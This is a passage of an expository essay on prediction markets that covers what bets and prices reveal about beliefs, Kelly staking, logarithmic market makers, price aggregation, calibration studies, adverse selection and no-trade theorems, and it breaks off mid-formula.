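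A contract on Democratic control of the Senate in 2012 shows how far the two can differ. It traded on Intrade, an Irish exchange popular with Americans. As Princeton Election Consortium's *Predictions* explained at the time, the contract would not count two independents, Bernie Sanders and Angus King. It needed 51 actual Democrats, or 50 and Barack Obama's re-election. The price was 59% while the site's poll-based probability was 39%. A trader could therefore expect the Democrats to run the Senate with the independents' help and still sell at 59 cents, for an expected profit of 20 cents by the site's number. (The Democrats went on to win 53 seats of their own, so that sale would have lost money.)

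The difference is larger when no outside fact settles the question. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose markets on questions such as which of several language models is best at a task. Traders submit test questions, and the market picks a winner at random, giving models that answer more of them correctly a better chance. A setting called the temperature determines how strongly the draw favours the leader. At a temperature of 0.1, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly has about an 88% chance of beating one that answers 40%. Even a trader who is certain that the first model is better, and certain of those scores, should pay no more than 88 cents.

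### Enjoyment and headlines

Some people buy shares because it makes the evening more interesting. Twenty shares at 35 cents cost $7, and with p = 0.30 the expected loss is $1, which is less than the price of a cinema ticket. Two thousand shares have an expected loss of $100 and are unlikely to be a hundred times as enjoyable. Enjoyment can therefore explain a small position at a poor price, but it explains a large one much less well.

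Other people trade to move the price. Midas Oracle's *Copernican Principle* describes manipulators as people who don't care about out-predicting anyone and want to buy a signal they value for private reasons. Suppose a campaign worker with p = 0.30 buys 1,000 shares of her candidate at an average of 45 cents. She expects to lose $150, but if a day of headlines about a close race is worth more than that to her, the trade is consistent with her estimate. The exchange or the law may still forbid it. In October 2012, what appeared to be a single trader on Intrade raised Mitt Romney's price from about 41 to 49 within minutes, according to a news report RolandOfEld quotes in *Put your money where your mouth is*. The purchases alone don't show whether that trader wanted headlines, was hedging, or thought Romney was cheap.

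### A test, and how to keep it honest

A trader can separate these cases from error by writing down, for each outcome, everything that the position changes for her. The list should include her other gains and losses, how useful money would be to her, the price at which she plans to sell, the chance of an unusual settlement, and anything she gets from the position besides money. If she still expects to be worse off with the position than without it, the position is a mistake by her own standards. The trader who paid 65 cents with an estimate of 45% made such a mistake if she has nothing to insure, plans to hold until settlement, has read the rules and gets no enjoyment from the bet.

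However, anyone can pass by inventing the right entry. By the formula above, the trader with an estimate of 45% could defend her 65 cents by claiming that a dollar is worth 2.27 times as much to her if the event happens. Someone with an estimate of 5% could defend the same price with a factor of about 35. Baccelli shows that the problem is general, because many combinations of probabilities and values fit the same choices equally well. He concludes that identifying a person's beliefs requires information about their preferences beyond their choices. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Smith's post made the point more simply, saying that a bet shows that the bettor thinks it will do them some good.

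Each of these excuses has consequences for the trader's other trades, which limits when she can use it. A hedger should be able to point to the loss she is insuring, buy the cheapest insurance available, and sell when the risk is gone. Someone who really values a dollar 2.27 times as much in one outcome should be eager to buy anything else that pays in that outcome. Neither a factor like this nor a need for bus fare can justify both buying at 65 cents and selling at 46. It helps to write the reason down before buying, because a reason given only after the price has fallen deserves little trust.

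### What does a bet, or a refusal, reveal?

On 4 February 2008, the day before the Super Tuesday primaries, Intrade prices put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the Democratic nomination at 53% and Barack Obama's at 47%. In "Buy Now Or Forever Hold Your Peace", a post on the rationality blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky told readers who thought they knew better to buy at once. He argued that anyone who didn't buy did not really believe they knew something the price didn't reflect. He made exceptions for people who didn't understand expected utility or to whom losing fifty dollars would matter to an improbable degree.

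The expected profit was small, though. At 53 cents, the $250 that he thought a reader could deposit by credit card bought about 471 shares. Before fees, a reader who put Clinton's chance at 60% would expect to make $33, and one who put it at 90% would expect $174. One commenter replied that American card processors would refuse the payment. Another said a friend had spent about five hours on an arbitrage in 2004 and made $250, which was less per hour than the commenter earned from consulting. An evening spent opening an account could easily be worth more than $33 to the reader at 60%, but lack of time is a weaker reason for the reader at 90% not to bet.

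A different commenter proposed testing people who say they have a principle against betting by offering them the chance to bet, at even money, that Obama will get more than 10% of the vote, since anyone who accepts has no such principle.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argued for betting in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). Nate Silver, whose election model favoured Obama at between 3 and 4 to 1, had offered a critic a bet, and the public editor of the *New York Times* disapproved. Tabarrok replied that bets cost people who talk nonsense more than people who don't, so a willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He added that Silver didn't need to bet on Obama. Silver should have been willing to take either side at his model's odds, and a coin toss could decide which.

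The coin toss is a weaker check than it seems. If Silver had published 80% while privately believing 65%, he would expect to lose 15 cents on each Obama share and gain 15 cents on each Romney share. That averages to zero, the same as if he had published 65%. Misstating his view would increase only the variance of his winnings, which equals the expected Brier score of the published odds, so the toss encourages accuracy only in people who dislike risk. De Finetti let the critic choose the side, which is a stricter check.

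Noah Smith's reply relied on two bets he had made about whether American inflation would pass 5% by July 2015. Brad DeLong gave him 50-to-1 odds that it wouldn't, and Smith gave Patrick Chovanec 25-to-1 odds that it wouldn't. Smith's results, in pizza dinners, were as follows:

| | Inflation passes 5% | Inflation stays below |
|---|---|---|
| Bet with DeLong | +50 | −1 |
| Bet with Chovanec | −25 | +1 |
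| Both together | +25 | 0 |

The first bet alone suggests that Smith put the chance above about 2%, and the second alone suggests that he put it below about 4%. Together, they are consistent with any estimate. Smith added that even without the second bet, one would need to know the rest of his finances to infer his estimate, since cash in the bank loses value when prices rise. He also admitted to wanting an excuse for pizza and something to blog about. He agreed with Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, that portfolios reveal beliefs while bets reveal personality and posturing.

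Tabarrok answered in *Bets and Beliefs* on Marginal Revolution that Smith's trick is rarely available, because most bets create a claim that nobody else is trading. He had once bet on what an expert would say when asked a particular question, which seems hard to hedge. Portfolios reveal beliefs less well than bets, he argued, because there are far more possible futures than assets. Bryan Caplan agreed in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* on Bet On It, adding that most people hardly ever change their investments and don't think about their whole portfolio when they bet on inflation. Cowen replied that if people are indifferent among a wide range of portfolios, a small bet leaves them almost no worse off and works more like cheering for a team. He also teased Caplan for trusting the smallest stakes most, when Caplan's own theory holds that people become more rational as the stakes rise.

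Tabarrok and Caplan seem right about the usual case. Few people have an offsetting bet, and DeLong's willingness to offer 50 to 1 was some evidence of what DeLong believed. But Smith needed only one example to show that a bet doesn't settle what the bettor believes. Traders on a large exchange can hedge easily, so they are more like Smith than like Tabarrok and his expert.

Refusals to bet are harder to interpret. Caplan draws the strongest conclusion from them in Bet On It's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, where he writes that people who refuse all bets know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about. A post on Econlib objects that this is like taunting a boy who won't pull a girl's ponytail, when he may be refusing out of kindness rather than fear. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, accepts that hedging and self-deception complicate matters, but thinks the prospect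 of winning should often outweigh these drawbacks, so a refusal still carries some information. He also worries that a duty to bet would push people into repeating conventional opinions.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of people who sincerely hold a bold opinion will bet on it when challenged, and that 5% of people who voice one without believing it will. If a speaker is equally likely to be either, accepting the bet raises the chance that she is sincere from 50% to 89%. Refusing lowers it only to 39%, because most sincere people refuse too. They may dislike gambling, not want to tie up the money, or suspect that anyone so keen to bet knows something they don't. A refusal would be stronger evidence of insincerity if nearly every sincere person accepted, which is most plausible when the claimed edge is large and the bet takes a minute to place.

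## How large should the position be, and what price results?

A trader who wants only the highest expected profit stakes all her money whenever p is above the price, but she will probably lose everything if she does this repeatedly. Suppose she has p = 0.60, can buy YES at 50 cents, and finds ten such bets in a row. If she stakes everything each time, her average result is about six times her starting wealth, but she has only a 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets and multiplying her money by 1,024, and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing.

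In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead. Each bet multiplies a bettor's wealth by some factor, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the average change in the logarithm determines how fast wealth grows over a long series of bets. Kelly wrote about horse races, and *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (Meister, 2024) works out the stake for a $1 contract.

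### The Kelly bet

Suppose the trader stakes a fraction f of her wealth on YES at price q. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f(1 − q)/q, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Her expected log growth is

p × ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f).

This is highest where its derivative with respect to f is zero, which means

p(1 − q) / (q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f).

Multiplying out and solving for f gives the Kelly bet:

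f = (p − q) / (1 − q).

With p = 0.60 and q = 0.50, she should stake 0.10/0.50, or 20% of her wealth. If she has $1,000, she buys 400 shares for $200. The table compares this stake with others.

| Stake | Wealth after a win | Wealth after a loss | Expected log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,100 | $900 | 0.015 |
| 20% | $1,200 | $800 | 0.020 |
| 40% | $1,400 | $600 | −0.002 |
| 100% | $2,000 | $0 | minus infinity |

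If she makes 100 such bets and wins 60, staking 20% each time turns $1,000 into about $7,500. Staking 40% leaves her with about $780, even though her 60% was exactly right and every bet had a positive expected profit. Meister shows that the lost growth rises with the square of the error in the stake, so small errors do little harm. In this example, staking half the Kelly amount keeps three-quarters of the growth, while staking double loses all of it, so cautious bettors often stake only a fraction of what the formula gives.

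The stake depends on the price as well as the edge. An edge of 10 cents justifies staking 11% of wealth at a price of 10 cents, 20% at 50 cents and 50% at 80 cents, where the trader thinks she will lose only one time in ten. If p is below the price, she buys NO instead and, by the same reasoning, stakes (q − p)/q of her wealth. Fees count as part of the price. The trader who assigned a probability of p = 0.40 to inflation above 0.3% and faced an ask of 32 cents would stake about 12% of her wealth without a fee, and just under 10% with Kalshi's fee.

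### What a position implies about its owner's probability

Solving the formula for p gives

p = q + f(1 − q).

Someone with 20% of her wealth in YES shares at 50 cents is therefore making the same bet as a Kelly bettor with p = 0.60. The fraction f must be calculated at current prices. Suppose the price rises to 55 cents after she buys her 400 shares. They are now worth $220 of her $1,020 total wealth, so f is 0.216 and the implied probability is 0.55 + 0.216 × 0.45, or about 65%. If she still believes 60%, the Kelly stake has fallen to 11% of her wealth, about 206 shares, and she should sell the other 194. Keeping all 400 would be consistent with her estimate, but it would be a bigger bet than the Kelly stake.

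It often helps to write the same relation in odds:

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × (wealth if the event happens) / (wealth if it fails).

This version can include gains and losses outside the market. The shopkeeper who feared a tariff had $40,000, put its probability at 30%, and had a Kelly bettor's attitude to risk. She bought about 1,980 YES shares at 35 cents. An observer who knew nothing about her shop would infer that she put the probability at 36%. Once the observer includes the $10,000 that the tariff would cost her, the formula gives 30%.

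But an observer can work out a trader's probability from her position only if she is a Kelly bettor who plans to hold until settlement, has no other bets open, and was able to buy as much as she wanted at the stated price. If she always stakes half the Kelly amount, a 20% position at 50 cents means her probability is 70%, not 60%. The observer also needs to know her total wealth. If the $1,000 is only what she keeps at the exchange and she has $100,000 altogether, her $200 stake implies a probability of 50.1%. Few outsiders could know all this, but the trader does, and she can use the formula to check whether her position is a sensible size.

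### Moving the price of an automated market maker

In an order book, a small trader's opinion affects the size of her position but barely moves the price. Some prediction markets instead use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it after each trade. A sponsor can pay for one when a new market has few traders because everyone is waiting for others to arrive. The best-known design comes from Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007).

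Hanson starts from a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, if that probability was r, she receives b × ln(r) plus a constant, where b is a dollar amount the sponsor chooses. Hanson lets anyone replace the current forecast with a new one if she pays the old forecast's score and receives the new forecast's score.

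Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe an equivalent version that is easier to run as a market. If traders hold Y shares of YES and N shares of NO, the market maker keeps track of a cost function, which for Hanson's rule is

C(Y, N) = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

A trader pays the increase in C that her purchase causes. The price of the next sliver of a YES share is the slope of C with respect to Y:

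q = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

The price rises smoothly as she buys. A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about expected profit, keeps buying while the price is below p, because each further sliver is worth more to her than it costs. She stops when the price reaches exactly p. By then she stands to gain b × ln(p/q) if the event happens, where q is the price before she arrived, and b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), a negative number, if it doesn't. Her expected profit is

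b × [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

Let b be $100 and the opening price 50 cents. A trader with p = 0.60 buys 40.5 shares for $22.31, about 55 cents each, which raises the price to 60 cents. She gains $18.23 if the event happens and loses $22.31 if it doesn't, so her expected profit is $2.01.

That $2.01 is b times the Kelly bettor's growth of 0.0201. The two match because a Kelly bet multiplies wealth by p/q after a win and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) after a loss, so the expression in square brackets is also the Kelly bettor's expected log growth. Statisticians call this expression the Kullback–Leibler divergence and use it to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. In both markets, it measures how much the trader expects to gain, by her own probabilities, from betting against the price.

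The price reaches p only if the trader is risk-neutral, has enough cash and pays no fee. A Kelly bettor with p = 0.60 would stop near 55 cents if her total wealth were $100, and just short of 60 cents if it were $10,000. The result also assumes that the trader trades only once. If she can trade again later, she might first push the price away from p to mislead others and profit from their mistakes.

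The sponsor's possible loss is limited. Each trader's payment to the previous forecaster cancels out of the total, so the sponsor's cost depends only on the opening and final prices. If a second trader moves the price from 60 to 75 cents and the event happens, the two traders together collect $40.55, the same amount one trader would have collected for moving it from 50 to 75. Starting from 50 cents with two outcomes, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69.31 here. A larger b raises that limit and makes the price harder to move.

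### From many beliefs to one price

Most trading on Kalshi and Polymarket is between traders, with no sponsor paying for it. Every YES share then has a matching NO share, so the price has to settle where demand for YES and NO shares is equal. What that price means depends on how traders choose their stakes.

Suppose first that everyone is a Kelly bettor. A trader with wealth W and probability p stakes fW dollars at q dollars a share, and so wants

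W(p − q) / (q(1 − q))

YES shares. A negative number means that she wants to sell. The market clears when these demands add up to zero. Every trader faces the same q(1 − q), so it drops out, leaving the condition that W(p − q) must sum to zero across traders. Therefore

q = (sum of W × p) / (sum of W).

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price is the simple average, which is Wolfers and Zitzewitz's main result. Three equally rich traders with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 90% produce a price of 60 cents. If the trader at 90% has $8,000 and the others have $1,000 each, the price is 81 cents.

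Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that weighting by wealth may improve the price, since people with a history of good judgement tend to become richer. For example, the three traders start equally rich, but if the event occurs, the trader at 30% loses half her wealth, the trader at 60% breaks even, and the trader at 90% increases her wealth by half. If they then gave the same probabilities as before for a new event, its price would be 70 cents. However, a trader can also become rich through luck or bring in money from elsewhere.

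Manski assumes instead that traders are risk-neutral and have fixed budgets, so that each of them puts the entire budget on whichever side looks cheap. Let S be the share of all the money that belongs to people whose probability is above q. That money buys S/q shares of YES for each dollar in the market, while the rest buys (1 − S)/(1 − q) shares of NO. The two must be equal, which happens only when

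S = q.

At a price of 80 cents, people who put the chance above 80% own 80% of the money. Out of every $100, they spend $80 on 100 YES shares and the others spend $20 on 100 NO shares.

In this model, the price only loosely constrains traders' average belief. At a price of 80 cents, the people buying YES could all be certain the event will happen, while the people buying NO could all put its probability just under 80%. The average, weighted by money, would then be close to 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.96. If instead the YES buyers were barely above 80% and the NO buyers were certain the event wouldn't happen, the average would be near 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. In general, at a price of q, the average can lie anywhere between q² and 2q − q². The range is widest at a price of 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%. Manski applies the result to a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power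 in Iraq by June 2003. It traded at 75 cents in October 2002, so traders' average belief could have been anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

The two models can produce different prices from the same opinions. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly between 60% and 100%. Kelly bettors produce a price of 80 cents, which matches the average belief. Risk-neutral traders produce a price of about 71 cents, because that is the only price equal to the fraction of beliefs above it.

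Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that Manski's traders are an extreme case. They try several attitudes to risk and find that when beliefs are spread over about 10 percentage points, the price is typically within one point of the average belief. The gap grows as beliefs spread further apart. Traders less cautious than Kelly bettors tend to move the price towards 50 cents, and more cautious ones tend to move it towards $0 or $1. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Under every combination of assumptions Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, an average belief close to 55% fitted both the price and the polls.

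Wolfers and Zitzewitz's reply is persuasive for markets where people roughly agree, but less so for a bitter election, where many traders may be nearly certain of opposite results. They also assume that traders have no other stake in the event. In a market full of hedgers, the price could differ noticeably from the traders' average belief.

### When the order of trading matters

Both of these models find a single price at which everybody trades. With an automated market maker, people trade one at a time, and the last to arrive can have far too much influence. If the traders at 30%, 60% and 90% are risk-neutral, have plenty of cash and trade once each, every trader moves the price to her own probability, so the final price is 30, 60 or 90 cents depending on who comes last. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied markets of this kind in 2010. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) note in *Price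 Interpretability of Prediction Markets* that the last posted price in this setting depends on the order of the traders.

Caution and repeated trading reduce the problem. A cautious trader doesn't move the price all the way to her own belief, and she can trade again after others have moved it. Sethi and Wortman Vaughan (2016) find that the price on which such traders settle still depends on their order and on the market maker's cost function, but in their simulations it is close to an average of beliefs weighted by budgets. This average includes the opening price as one more belief, weighted by the sponsor's maximum loss. If the three traders have $100 each and the market maker opens at 50 cents with b = $100, this approximation gives about 58 cents.

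Yu and colleagues prove that the order of trading makes no difference for traders with exponential utility, whose willingness to take a risk doesn't change with their wealth. The price settles at a geometric mean of their beliefs rather than an ordinary average. For a wider class of traders that includes Kelly bettors, order can matter, but its effect fades as the number of traders grows. A single late price in a thin market may therefore reflect the last trader's belief more than the average belief.

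### How often do events at a given price happen?

Traders' average belief can be wrong, so a price that matches it might still be a poor forecast. The usual check is calibration, which means that events priced at 70 cents should happen about 70% of the time. In *The knowability of the future*, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (2026) checked about one million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, the play-money market Manifold, and Metaculus, a forecasting site where people state probabilities without trading. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts in some important areas had systematic errors.

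Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that a market that gave every sports team a 50% chance in every game would be perfectly calibrated, since half of all teams win, but useless. He prefers the Brier score, which rewards prices for separating the events that happen from those that don't.

The two measures differ in practice. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. The table gives the Kalshi results, with larger trades given more weight.

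| Subject | Average gap between price and frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 11.7 points | 0.119 |
| Entertainment | 2.2 points | 0.160 |
| Finance | 1.6 points | 0.156 |
| Weather | 1.6 points | 0.172 |
| Sports | 0.8 points | 0.185 |
| Crypto | 0.7 points | 0.174 |

Political prices were by far the worst calibrated, yet they had the lowest squared error. They were generally higher for likely events than for unlikely ones, but they stayed too close to 50 cents. Le estimates that political contracts trading at 70 cents about a week before the result had a chance of around 83% of paying out. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50 cents, while sports and crypto prices there were nearly calibrated. Weather prices on Kalshi were too extreme in the last two days before the result.

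Manski's model is one possible explanation for the political pattern, since risk-neutral traders with widely spread beliefs can hold the price nearer to 50 cents than their average belief. Le suggests strong disagreement as a cause but cannot separate it from others. Another possible cause is that a buyer's money is locked up until settlement, and *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) adjusts prices for this wait. Someone who is certain of an event a year away and can earn 4% elsewhere should pay only 96 cents. This may help explain why prices in most subjects drift towards 50 cents at long horizons, but it can't explain a gap of 13 cents with a week to go, when the lost interest is less than a tenth of a cent.

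Researchers' results also depend on how they weight contracts. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used 588 million Polymarket trades to calculate what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the market resolved. Shares bought below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, and shares bought at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. For a share priced at 5 cents, a 19% loss means the event happens about 4% of the time rather than 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the 19.3-cent loss includes zero. When they gave every contract equal weight, cheap shares lost 6.3%. When they first grouped related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election, and weighted each group equally, cheap shares gained 4.1%.

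Even in sports, a price can need adjusting. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) used 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of games and found excellent calibration in the middle of a contract's life but sharp departures from it near the end. Parlays, which pay only if several results all come in, were overpriced relative to the product of the separate prices, and the excess grew with the number of results.

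For most of the campaign before the November 2026 midterm elections, prediction markets did no better than models based on polls and similar indicators, according to a *New York Times* analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). The markets did better as election day approached and the polls became out of date.

A trader who relies on Le's correction when buying political favourites at 70 cents would take p = 0.83 and, under the Kelly formula, stake 43% of her wealth. But Le's millions of trades cover only 850 separate political events on Kalshi, and allowing for that makes the margins of error about 50 times as large as if every trade were independent. If the true chance is 75%, the right stake is 17%, and a trader who repeatedly stakes 43% will probably see her wealth shrink, even though she is right that the shares are underpriced.

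## Should you trade on a disagreement with the market or revise your estimate?

When a trader thinks an event has a 60% chance and sees YES on sale at 40 cents, the sellers may be mistaken, or they may know something she doesn't. The Kelly formula calculates her stake from her estimate p, but p should already include whatever she can learn from the price, and working that out is often harder than calculating the stake.

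### Adding your own evidence to the price

*A semi-technical question about prediction markets and private info*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives the example of a loaded die that lands on one face half the time and on each of the others a tenth of the time. Nobody knows which face is favoured. A trader rolls the die once in private and gets a 6. By Bayes' rule, she now gives 6 a 50% chance of being the favoured face and each other face 10%. She then finds a market on the question, where a share in 3 costs 50 cents and a share in any other face costs 10 cents.

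If the market's prices reflect every earlier roll but not hers, they are the probabilities she would have held after seeing those rolls, so she can start from them and update on her own roll. The market's odds on the six faces are 1:1:5:1:1:1. Rolling a 6 is five times as likely if 6 is the favoured face as if it isn't, so the odds become 1:1:5:1:1:5. Faces 3 and 6 then each have a 5/14 chance of being the favoured face, or about 36%, and every other face has about 7%.

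So she should revise her estimate for 6 from 50% to 36% and still buy it at 10 cents, with an edge of 26 cents instead of the 40 she first expected.

One participant considered what would happen if the market had also favoured 6. Her private estimate and the price would both be 50%, but she should still buy at 50 cents, because her roll would be new evidence for what the market already favoured. The odds on 6 against each other face would be 25 to 1, which makes its chance 83%.

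The calculation depends on what traders already know, which you can't tell from prices alone. Another participant pointed out that the same six prices could mean something quite different if the shares paid on the next roll. A price of 50 cents for 3 would then suggest that traders were practically certain 3 was the favoured face. A single 6 should hardly change their minds, since a 6 comes up a tenth of the time even when 3 is favoured. The participant suggested judging how much information lies behind a price by how much it moves.

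### When a stranger accepts your offer

A trader who posts prices has a further problem, because she learns something when somebody accepts one. Suppose a fair coin has been flipped. She hasn't seen the result, but there is a 50% chance that Bob has, and she is considering quoting him prices for a share that pays $1 on heads. Bob will buy on heads and sell on tails if he knows the result, and otherwise will buy or sell at random.

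| | Chance that Bob buys | Chance that Bob sells |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Tails | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.75 |

Heads and tails were equally likely, so if Bob offers to buy, the probability of heads rises to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75, and she should ask for at least 75 cents. If she asked for 60 cents, she would seem to have a 10-cent edge, given her belief of 50%, but she would lose 15 cents on average each time Bob bought. By the same reasoning, she should bid no more than 25 cents.

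These quotes are consistent with her belief that the probability of heads is 0.50. She sells a share only if Bob buys one, and her probability of heads given that Bob buys is 0.75. Her probability given that he sells is 0.25, and since he is equally likely to buy or sell, the two average to 0.50.

Economists call this adverse selection, and Glosten and Milgrom (1985) used it in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* to explain why spreads exist. Even a dealer with no costs and no profits has to quote a spread, because she loses money to customers who know more than she does and has to recover it from the rest. In the coin example, half the customers who buy at 75 cents know the coin landed heads and gain 25 cents, while the other half are guessing and overpay by 25 cents. If the chance that a customer is informed is ρ, the break-even ask is (1 + ρ)/2 and the bid is (1 −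 ρ)/2, so the spread equals ρ. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) describes the same pattern in a market for an asset worth either 0 or 1.

Each trade also changes the next quotes. After selling a share to Bob, the dealer believes heads has a 75% chance. If another stranger arrives who is as likely as Bob to be informed, she should bid 50 cents and ask 90, because her belief would fall to 50% if the stranger sold and rise to 90% if the stranger bought. Glosten and Milgrom prove that the dealer's valuation and the insiders' tend to converge as trading continues.

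But trading may not continue. If uninformed customers will pay no more than 70 cents, they all leave at an ask of 75. Anyone still buying must then know that the coin landed heads, so the dealer can break even only by asking a full dollar. At 70 cents or less, she keeps the uninformed customers but loses money. Glosten and Milgrom note that a market that closes for this reason stays closed until the insiders leave or their information comes out some other way, since there are no trades to reveal it. An automated market maker like Hanson's can keep trading because a sponsor has agreed to bear the loss.

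On an ordinary exchange, anyone who posts an offer is in the same position as a dealer. A trader with p = 0.30 might consider bidding 29 cents for YES. If learning that someone had accepted that bid would lower her estimate to 27%, she should bid less than 27 cents.

### Two theorems against disagreement

The coin market depends on Bob's guessing. If he traded only when he expected a profit, he would never pay more than 50 cents without information, so the dealer could never safely sell to him. Two theorems extend this reasoning to people who are all rational and know that the others are too.

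In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start with the same probabilities and then learn different things, their new probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's number, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. They don't have to share their evidence because, as Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson put it, another person's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows" (quoted in Econlib, *Cowen and Hanson’s “Are Disagreements Honest?” summarizes the theoretical case*, 2015).

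In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) consider whether a grain trader who gets a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season should speculate on it. They conclude that, under certain conditions, he will find nobody to trade with.

They give an example that is worth following through. (The names and the sealed report are added here to make it easier to follow.) A sealed report has a grade from 1 to 5, and these are the probabilities of each grade together with each outcome:

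| Grade | Event happens | Event fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ruth can tell only whether the grade is in the group 1–2, 3–4 or 5. Sam can tell only whether it is in the group 1, 2–3 or 4–5. The grade is 3. Ruth knows it is 3 or 4, so she puts the event at 0.20/0.30, or 67%. Sam knows it is 2 or 3, so he puts it at 33%. If Ruth buys a YES share from Sam at 50 cents, each expects to gain 17 cents.

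Thinking one step ahead doesn't stop them. Ruth can work out that Sam would be willing to sell whether the grade was 3 or 4, because with a 4 he would put the event at 44%. She therefore seems to learn nothing from his willingness, and Sam can reason the same way about her.

The trade fails if Ruth and Sam each consider why the other would agree to it. Suppose Ruth knows only that the grade is 1 or 2. If it were 1, Sam would know it, put the event at 80%, and refuse to sell. So if he agrees to sell, she will conclude that the grade is 2, where the event has a 25% chance, and refuse to buy. Now suppose Sam knows only that the grade is 4 or 5. Ruth would never buy at 5, so if she agrees to buy, he will conclude that the grade is 4, where the event has a 75% chance, and refuse to sell.

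Now Ruth, who knows the grade is 3 or 4, can see that Sam will go through with the sale only if it is 3. The event has a 50% chance at that grade, so her expected gain of 17 cents is gone. Sam reasons the same way and finds that he has no expected gain either. If they are even slightly averse to risk, they won't trade.

Milgrom and Stokey's general theorem is that, under certain conditions, private information gives nobody a reason to trade. Nobody can like risk for its own sake, and earlier trading must have used up every gain from insurance or from differences in prior opinion. The traders must also interpret new information the same way, agreeing on how likely each piece of it is if the event happens and if it doesn't. When a trade takes place, it must be common knowledge that everyone involved finds it acceptable. Milgrom and Stokey add that the economist Milton Harris called this the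 Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

Milgrom and Stokey also show that if markets reopen after people receive their private information, the change in prices "swamps" that information, so once a trader has seen how prices moved, her own signal adds nothing to her estimate. In the die example, prices would somehow already reflect the woman's 6.

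### Why people trade anyway

Real markets violate each of these conditions. The shopkeeper who buys insurance against a tariff and the fan who wants an interesting evening both have gains from trade that earlier rounds have not used up. Few traders reason as far as Ruth and Sam, and even fewer can be sure that the other side does. A sponsor may also add money to the market.

People also start with different opinions. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009) argue in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* that this is the realistic assumption for one-off events such as elections, where nobody has much experience to draw on. In their model, traders can infer everybody's information from the price and agree on how to interpret that information, but they still trade because their prior opinions differ. Each trader has a limited budget, as on the Iowa Electronic Markets.

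They find that the price moves too little in response to news. In their example, Italy and Denmark are in a football final, and people are more optimistic about Italy the further south they live. Good news for Italy makes Italy shares more expensive, so the southerners can buy fewer with their budgets. The rest will sell only if the price is low enough to tempt some northerners who were betting on Denmark.

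The effect can be large. Suppose prior opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the price starts at 50 cents. Then news arrives that is four times as likely if Italy is going to win as if it isn't. Someone who began at 50% should move to 80%. But if the market clears as in Manski's model, when the share of money held by people whose estimates are above the price equals the price, the price rises to only 67 cents. A trader who began at 50% can reasonably buy at that price, even knowing that everyone else has seen the same news. The gap shrinks when people's prior opinions are closer together.

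Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish between learning somebody else's information, which is a reason to revise, and learning that somebody started from a different opinion, which is not. A price mixes the two, and a trader can easily decide that the other side has only opinions while she has information. I think she should be able to support that belief by saying who is probably on the other side and why they would accept a bad price, or by naming a particular fact that the market has probably missed. If she can do neither, she should move her estimate most of the way to the price.

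### How far to move

Bill Benter, who made his living from a computer model of Hong Kong horse races, found a way to let past results decide. He first estimated each horse's chance of winning from data such as its past performances. He then combined his probability p for each horse with the public's probability q, taken from the betting odds after removing the racecourse's cut:

combined probability = p^α × q^β / (the sum of p^α × q^β over all horses in the race).

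This is the same as adding the logarithms of the two probabilities, weighted by α and β, and converting back to probabilities that total 100% in each race. The weights are those that would have best predicted the winners of past races. If α is 0 and β is 1, the model's estimates add nothing and the formula gives the public's probabilities unchanged. In the die example, both weights are 1 because the market and the trader had seen entirely separate rolls.

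For a yes-or-no event, the formula becomes

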